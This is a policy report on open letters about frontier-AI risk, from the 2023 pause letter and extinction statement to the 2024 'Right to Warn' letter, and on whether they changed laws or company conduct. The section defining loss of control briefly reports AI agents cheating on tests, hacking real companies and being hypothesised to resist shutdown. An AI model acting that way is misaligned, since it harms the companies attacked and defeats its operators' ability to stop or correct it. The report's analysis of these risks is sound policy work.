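# Open letters from AI researchers and employees on severe risks from frontier models, and what they have achieved

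## What these letters are and how their effects can be judged

Since 2023, AI researchers, employees of AI companies and sometimes those companies' chief executives have signed public letters about severe risks from the most capable AI models. The signers warn that such models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or that an AI system could escape human control. An open letter here means a public text with named or verified signatories, addressed to a government, a company or the public. The shortest are usually called statements. Hardly any of the signers can make law, and many work for the firms whose products they warn about, so it is fair to ask what a lawmaker can learn from the signature of someone who builds AI, and what that signature can change.

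### The risks in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it in March 2023, but newer models are now far more capable. The term therefore covers a changing group of models, which only a few companies can build.

Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a model to do serious harm. For example, someone might order pieces of synthetic DNA and ask a model how to turn them into a virus. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, scientists have known for more than twenty years that they can reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA, and AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedure.

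Such a score does not by itself measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Suppose an amateur finds a laboratory protocol online but cannot work out why the experiment keeps failing. The model provides uplift if it finds the mistake and a search engine does not, but not if it only repeats the protocol. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, which an exam score does not do.

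Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might break into another company's network to pass a test and keep running when its operators try to shut it down. Part of this has already happened. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state AI laws cited recent reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies, and called these behaviours a warning shot (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). An agent that misbehaves but still stops when its operators intervene does not meet the full definition.

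Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. A government can reduce misuse by controlling who gets dangerous materials or model features, while remedies for loss of control would focus on how companies develop and test the models.

### Four ways a letter can work

Employees of AI companies see test results and internal disputes that lawmakers do not, and they can pass on some of that knowledge by signing a letter. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made this argument in 2024. In a passage quoted by The Hill, they wrote that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Such agreements also limit what a letter can disclose, so lawmakers may learn that someone with access is worried but rarely learn what that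 person saw.

The value of a signature depends partly on who signs. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. So did 267 of the 1,134 AI company staff on a July 2026 list, according to akrolsmir's copy of the signatories, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anonymity protects employees but prevents outsiders from judging their seniority or expertise. What the signer stands to lose matters too. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reported that in June 2026 Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA, joined a call for a law that would bind them. The law would require synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of dangerous use. Support for a rule is better evidence when it comes from a firm that would have to obey it. Lawmakers should still be a little careful, since a manufacturer that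 already screens its orders gains if the law imposes the same cost on its competitors.

A letter can also inform the signers about each other. An engineer who thinks development is moving too fast may keep quiet if she believes her colleagues disagree, and company leaders face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the race between laboratories as a collective action problem in which all would be better off cooperating, but each believes it gains by defecting. The staff who signed the July 2026 statement described their own position similarly. They wrote that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

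When employees of rival companies sign the same list, it is harder for any of those companies to claim that nobody else would support a slowdown. The signatures do not bind the companies, though, so each still has an incentive to defect. Signers were also unevenly spread, with 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta in akrolsmir's copy of the list. These counts are not adjusted for the number of people each company employs, but they suggest that a rival would learn more from the list about opinion at Anthropic than at Meta.

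Some signers mainly want to put a demand on the agenda. Ben Brooks, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening and hoped it would help to "spur progress on the Hill", meaning in Congress (Berkman Klein Center, *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2026). A precise request helps with this because legislative staff can turn a demand that sellers screen orders and keep records into bill text fairly directly. With a general warning, they have to work out the remedy themselves.

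Finally, a politician who already favours a measure can use a letter to defend it, or simply quote from the letter. A senator accused of hampering an industry can answer that the industry's own chief executives asked for the rule. Organisers seem to know this. In *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the DNA letter, stressed the breadth of the letter's support, which came from AI chief executives, Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and the DNA manufacturers themselves. That mix probably helps such a senator more than a longer list of names from one profession would.

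### Judging an effect

The effects of these letters can be ranked on four levels. The lowest is press attention, when news organisations report the letter. The second is citation by officials, when a legislator, minister or agency refers to the letter in a speech, hearing or document. The third is changed company conduct, when a firm alters a contract, policy or product plan. The highest is an adopted law or rule; pending and failed bills do not count. A change in law, official policy or company conduct counts as a traceable effect only if documents or the people responsible for the change link it to the letter.

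The condition is there because a law can follow a letter without being caused by it. The same event may have prompted both, such as a cyberattack that alarmed engineers and legislators. Organisers may also time a letter to support a bill that is already moving. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on DNA screening in February 2026, as Mint noted, about four months before the chief executives wrote to Congress. Their letter could help the bill pass, but it could not have prompted the senators to introduce it.

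Public statements by executives need the same care. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of putting the race for more powerful models ahead of safety. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, according to ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026). Amodei had already signed the July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Fortune (2026) reported, so his interest in the idea predated Coxon's protest. Coxon may still have affected the timing of Amodei's call.

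Better evidence comes from documents in which officials or executives credit a letter, such as the findings of a bill, an internal memo or testimony under oath. Dated drafts also help. If a clause first appears in a draft written after the letter and follows the letter's wording, influence is much more likely than if the clause had already been there for months. Another check is whether other states, agencies or firms were already preparing a similar measure. Credit from campaigners deserves less weight than credit from the people who made the decision, because campaigners have an interest in believing that such support matters. Mint reported, for example, that policy advocates considered the executives' backing a significant factor in the DNA bill's prospects.

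### Three earlier letters

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and attached a document with examples. Its signers included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the three founders of DeepMind, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. It did not ask for a law or for limits on any company, so people who disagreed about the danger could sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, signed, as did Oren Etzioni, who thought the press dwelt too much on the risks.

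The institute announced the letter on 11 January (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). Four days later Musk promised $10 million for research grants to carry out what the signers had called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The connection between the money and the letter is well documented, but it is less clear whether the letter caused the gift. Musk had signed the letter and attended the Puerto Rico conference from which it came, so he may have decided to give before the text was public.

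The second case concerned Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven* reported that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018, and that around a dozen later resigned. The letter, quoted in the Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, demanded that Google cancel the project and that it adopt and enforce a policy never to build "warfare technology".

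Google let the contract expire. It also published principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, which was a narrower promise than the staff had wanted. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the US privacy group EPIC, describes these principles as a response to the outcry over Maven. On the scale above, this is changed company conduct, with a reasonably clear link to the protest as a whole. The letter's effect is harder to separate from that of the resignations, or of the outside letter of support that more than a thousand AI researchers signed.

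Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Beatrice Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, that the number later reached about a thousand, and that management stood by the agreement. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told her that layoffs had weakened staff and that the company had made organising harder by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also point to OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted similar terms. The same kind of letter had very different results at Google in 2018 and 2026, which suggests that much of the 2018 letter's force came from how badly the company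 needed its staff.

The OpenAI letter of November 2023 is the clearest case of such leverage, although it concerned the company's leadership rather than the dangers of AI. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, a decision that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later attributed to his lack of candour and resistance to oversight. Employees wrote that they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The threat was credible because Microsoft had assured them of jobs, according to the letter's text in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the Monday after his dismissal, 747 of 770 employees (about 97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

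Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Investors had also pressed the board, so the staff letter was not the only pressure on it. Unusually direct evidence comes from one board member, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had helped remove Altman and then signed the letter for his return. He testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). His testimony explains his own change of side better than the other directors' decision to give way, but it is consistent with the plain reading that the signers won because they could leave and take the company's value with them.

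### The letters from 2023 to 2026

The signers of the later letters mostly made no such threat. They asked others to act, and from 2024 on they more often addressed a particular government or legislature. An August 2026 letter dealt with AI-enabled cyberattacks. A November 2026 statement was unusual in singling out one company, Anthropic, shortly before its shares began trading, as The National reported in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

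| Date | Letter | Addressee | Demand | Kind of signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | AI laboratories | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Researchers, technology executives, members of the public |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | None named | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Researchers, chief executives of AI companies, public figures |
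| March 2024 | Commitments on AI for protein design | The scientific community | Signers' own promise to work responsibly, including buying synthetic DNA only from makers that screen orders | Protein-design scientists |
| June 2024 | A Right to Warn about Advanced AI | AI companies | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation, and drop agreements that forbid such criticism | Current and former employees |
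| September 2024 | Employee letter on SB 1047 | The governor of California | Sign the state's AI safety bill | Current and former employees |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Governments | Agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026 | Scientists, former political leaders, some AI company staff |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | None named | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Scientists, religious leaders, political and public figures |
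| June 2026 | Letter on DNA synthesis screening | US Congress | Require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep records | AI chief executives, scientists, security experts, DNA manufacturers |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing, that is, deliberately slowing AI development | Employees and executives of AI companies |
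| November 2026 | The "misanthropic statement" | The public | Reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe AI company and its pursuit of power | Researchers, executives, academics |

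## The 2023 letters: a six-month pause and a one-sentence statement on extinction

The first two letters in the table appeared nine weeks apart in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute wrote a long letter with a precise demand, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. All three signed the statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, which was one sentence long and asked nobody in particular to act. No laboratory stopped training in response to either text, but politicians in Europe and the United States took up both, and the shorter one had more influence.

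### The demand for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public on 28 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips. The pause would have allowed companies to keep selling their existing models, including ChatGPT, and most AI research to continue.

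The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also wrote that not even the creators of the newest models could understand, predict or reliably control them, and it is hard to see how six months would have been enough to meet such a high standard. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) concedes part of this, saying that the wider reforms the institute wanted would take longer than six months.

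In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, the letter's threshold for a pause. The institute answered that most researchers accept compute, the total calculation used in a training run, as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above a set amount. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, while a model's abilities become clear only afterwards. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's compute secret, so a rival could not know whether its own next model would exceed the threshold. The signers also gave no method for checking that everyone had stopped.

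The pause letter was mainly about loss of control, and it covered misuse mostly as propaganda. It presented the risks as a series of questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? Biological weapons and cyberattacks, which dominate several of the later letters, do not appear in the text. The institute's staff raised biological weapons only in the FAQs, where they cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a drug-design model could generate new biochemical weapons.

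The signers also asked governments for new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Reporters focused much more on the pause, but governments found these other requests easier to work with.

### Who signed and who did not

About 1,100 people had signed by the time the first reports appeared. Kahn (2023) reported that they included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed, and both had advised the institute's staff on the draft. The other signers first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign. The count had passed 30,000 by September 2023 and stands at 31,810 on the institute's page.

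Fake signatures damaged the list's credibility in its first days. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish, and pranksters added names. Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top, which made it look as if Altman wanted his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president at the time, told Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake and that his staff had removed them and tightened their checks. Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were also falsely listed, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. On 31 March the institute promised that all the names at the top of the list were genuine. It made no such promise about the thousands further down, so the total should probably be read with caution.

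Very few signers worked at the laboratories that could have carried out the pause. The day after publication, Newser's *Open Letter Demands AI Labs Pause Sophisticated Work* (2023) cited TechCrunch's finding that nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic had signed. Falseto (2023) named three researchers who signed from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so her signature shows little about opinion inside DeepMind. The list showed lawmakers that many academics and entrepreneurs were worried, but it showed almost nothing about the views of people who had seen the next models.

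The institute's staff believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going. They offered no evidence for this, and Altman's public response did not support it. He complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

Musk's part in the letter also raised the suspicion that it was aimed at OpenAI. He had co-founded the company and left on bad terms, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that the campaign was not aimed at one company. That may well be true of the institute, but Musk's own commitment to a pause looks weaker, since he announced an AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four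 months after the letter came out.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's reference list began with a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of ever larger language models. Its authors included Mitchell, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four objected to how the institute had used their work, and on 31 March they published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded.

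They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. They mainly objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to an imagined future and away from what companies were already doing. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that such language misplaced responsibility, because people who imagine the system as a mind that acts for itself are less likely to hold its builders to account.

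Instead of a pause, the four authors wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and migrants under automated border surveillance. They rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever AI labs build, arguing that companies' profit-driven decisions determine the speed and direction of AI development.

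Tegmark answered that citing a paper only meant claiming that it supported one sentence, and that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. His staff wrote in the FAQs that present harms were "deeply concerning" and listed measures the institute had backed to address them, including the EU's AI Act. The letter also cited work by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He stood by the letter's contents and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

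The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs and calls for liability and watermarks, all of which bear on systems already in use, so the critics overstated their case when they claimed it addressed none of the ongoing harms. But they were right about the central demand. A pause in training new models would have done nothing for an artist or content moderator whom GPT-4 or an earlier system had already harmed, since those systems would have stayed on the market. The institute replied that people can care about both kinds of harm, but this does not fully answer the criticism, because the signers had asked for an emergency stop in response to only one of them.

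### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to CNN (2023).

The text deliberately names no policy. Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who agreed that the danger was serious but disagreed about how it would arise or what to do about it. He told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that a list of perhaps 30 measures would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text. The pause letter had just drawn such objections from Altman and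 Mitchell, who both attacked its vagueness about what the pause would cover.

The Center also wanted to create what it called common knowledge, because Hendrycks thought that many researchers worried in private and wrongly believed that few others did. He needed signers whom the field respected, so the organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then spread from them to the major laboratories. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which prevented fake signatures like those on the March letter.

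More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Several of their most senior colleagues also signed, including Ilya Sutskever and the technology chief Mira Murati at OpenAI, Shane Legg at DeepMind, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The scientists included Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with Russell and professors at Chinese universities. Other signers included Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives.

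The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader of Meta had signed. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed either.

Meyer argued that the statement's lack of detail was a big draw for people like Altman, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. The argument has some merit, but Altman had already told the Senate that he favoured government intervention and had backed licences for the largest models. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues had also proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The signers had policies to offer, but no single policy they could all endorse. Legislators could learn from the statement that the people building AI feared it, but not what legislation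 to write.

Bender repeated her objection that real harms came from companies and were "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to address only present harms or to ignore them.

### What governments did next

No laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, correcting an earlier version of the letter that claimed it already was. His remark fell well short of the verifiable pause by all developers that the signers had asked for. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December presented it as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Evidence of the letters' influence therefore has to come from what officials did, and the order of events matters in assessing it.

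The quickest official response the institute could point to came from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Within days of publication, the institute's staff wrote that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter" to press its member states on AI ethics. UNESCO's principles dated from 2021, so the letter at most gave it an occasion to promote a policy it already had.

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter with an open letter of their own. They included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act. The members rejected some of the pause letter's more alarmist claims but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules for the most powerful models and asked the American and European presidents to call a world summit.

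This shows that the people writing the law noticed the pause letter, but it is weaker evidence that the letter influenced them. EU governments had already added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the bill in December 2022, three months before the letter. By the spring, ChatGPT's success had made the subject hard for negotiators to avoid.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, and in the same speech urged lawmakers to adopt the AI Act quickly. Her use of the statement is documented, but only the timing connects the letters to the result of the final talks in December. Negotiators agreed on extra duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Future of Life Institute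 had suggested a compute threshold in March, but as a trigger for a pause, and other researchers were also proposing such thresholds for regulation. Von der Leyen's speech may have helped to keep up the pressure for a deal, but it does not explain the clause on systemic risk.

In Washington, the pause letter came up at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May, where Altman testified beside the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it. Altman told the senators that the letter was framed wrongly and that safety standards and audits mattered more than a fixed pause. The extinction statement appeared two weeks after the hearing. Bengio and Russell, who had signed both texts, and Amodei, who had signed the second, testified to the same subcommittee in July. Their signatures may have helped them get invited, but all three were obvious witnesses anyway.

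The dates also contradict a claim in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The center presented the White House as changing its tone on extinction, and cited a new federal research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from advanced AI. The White House released that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement. The pause letter came early enough to have influenced it, but a plan of that kind takes many months to write.

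President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they trained models using more than a certain amount of compute, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also required reports on very large computing clusters. These duties resemble the tracking of powerful systems and computing power that the pause letter had called for, and the order counted models that could evade human control as dangerous. But the order mentions neither letter, so the only link is that it came after them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

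The strongest documented link between the extinction statement and government action is in Britain, though it too rests only on timing. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, shared the statement online the day after its release and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". He had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic the week before, so he could have learned their views without it. On 7 June, eight days after the statement's release, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. A summit of that size was probably already in preparation when the statement came out.

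On 26 October, shortly before the summit, Sunak gave a speech on the dangers of AI. He quoted the extinction statement while describing the risk that humanity could lose control of AI, and he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He did not say that the statement had given him the idea, but he used it to explain why the government was acting. This is the closest thing to a traceable effect in 2023, though a modest one. The institute grew out of a government taskforce that Sunak had funded with £100 million in April, before the statement existed. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, chaired the taskforce. The statement may have strengthened the case for studying extreme risks. Sunak also said he would not rush to regulate, which was consistent with the statement because it called for no particular law.

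Both organisers had reason to count this activity as a success. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a stronger EU draft, congressional hearings and emergency White House meetings among the events since March. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had signed, called the public's response "mindblowing". But in the same release, Marcus wrote that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities, but no new laws, and that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data. He was right about the laws at the time, and the institute's list does not show that the letter caused any of the events. GPT-4 itself had alarmed many of the same officials in the same weeks.

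### The pause demand by 2026

The demand for a six-month pause lapsed in September 2023, and no prominent person or group renewed it in that form. The Future of Life Institute's next large campaign, launched in October 2025, dropped the fixed term and asked for a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions had been met. In its report on that campaign, The Decoder judged that the 2023 letter had not affected the industry's pace. Activists also kept using the word "pause". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the two campaign groups in its title faced questions in April 2026 after an attack on Altman. Some companies did slow their own work later that year, but for reasons that arose in 2026.

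People inside the laboratories revived the demand for a pause in a weaker form in the July 2026 statement on tools for a possible slowdown. Besides Amodei, its signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune. Amodei and Dragan had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, when Dragan was a professor at Berkeley. The new request was easier for a company to accept because it set no date for anyone to stop. It also took up a problem the pause letter had left open, how rival developers could slow down together and check that the others were doing so.

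## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and whistleblower protection

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked to be able to warn others about the risks they saw at work without losing their jobs or their money, a much narrower request than a pause. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to the authorities, the public or a designated channel. American law mostly protects people who report wrongdoing, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

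*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. For private companies, Congress has tended to legislate for one kind of wrongdoing at a time, often after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. An accountant who tells the securities regulator that her AI company is deceiving investors therefore has federal protection, but a biologist at the same company who reports that its new model helps amateurs make viruses may have none. Most states protect only reports of illegal acts, although New York also covers serious dangers to the public.

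### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company, often in exchange for severance pay or the right to keep shares. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the one OpenAI gave to departing staff. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity.

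Vested equity is share-based pay that an employee has already earned by staying long enough. Piper thought it was likely worth millions of dollars for a departing OpenAI employee. An ordinary severance deal offers extra money in return for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned, which put much more pressure on them to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. He had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Quartz reported in June that he had lost it, but by then OpenAI had told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity.

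Altman responded the day after Piper's first report. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he said the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he also called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity and carried Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they made his account harder to believe. It matters little that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, since people who believe a threat will keep quiet anyway.

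On 23 May OpenAI began releasing most former employees from the agreements, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It wrote to former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The open letter appeared twelve days later, so it cannot have caused the change. The credit belongs to Kokotajlo's refusal, the people who gave Vox the documents, and Piper's reporting.

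### What the signers asked for

Eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only named signer still at either company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement, endorsed the letter.

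The signers listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of AI systems and human extinction, but they did not describe any particular incident or test result. They complained that government oversight was weak, but made all four of their requests to the companies. They did not ask the companies to slow down.

The signatories first asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism "for risk-related concerns", and to stop punishing critics by withholding vested pay. OpenAI had just given up the worst of this practice, but its decision was voluntary and did not bind its rivals or its own future management. The request covered only criticism about risk, so a company could still have paid a departing employee not to insult its managers.

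The second request was for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. Verifiability is important because staff who use a hotline run by their employer otherwise have to trust the company not to trace them. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should let people deal with a concern without having to trust the company to handle it alone. An independent recipient would help with this, especially if the complaint were about the board.

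Third, the signers wanted companies to support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks with the public, as well as with regulators and the board, as long as staff protected trade secrets. Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other unpublished information. The exact method for training a model is an example of a trade secret, while an internal discussion about whether to delay a release is other confidential information. Companies usually forbid staff to reveal either, but Saunders argued that only trade secrets give a company a competitive advantage.

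The fourth request went furthest, asking companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that staff should avoid revealing more than necessary and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee might conclude that it had failed because the board disagreed with her, while the board might think it had listened carefully and reached a different view. A public warning can also do harm. Announcing that a particular model is good at designing viruses, for example, tells attackers which model to use. Companies therefore had some reason to resist the request beyond protecting their reputations, though this is an argument for a good independent channel rather than for keeping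 staff silent.

OpenAI told reporters that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports that OpenAI had announced the committee a week before the letter and that many of its members came from the company's own board. The hotline and committee did not meet the second request, because both belonged to the company. Google declined to comment when the letter appeared, and neither company promised to adopt the four principles.

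### What companies changed afterwards

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and ask for its consent before talking to federal authorities. An SEC rule already barred companies from obstructing reports to the commission about possible securities violations. The whistleblowers could therefore challenge the contracts under existing law, even though a dangerous model might have been legal.

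They also gave their complaint to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long supported whistleblowers. On 1 August he wrote to Altman asking to see the agreements. The complaint and Grassley's inquiry concerned OpenAI's contracts, which Vox had already made public. The Right to Warn letter probably added to the attention, but neither depended on it.

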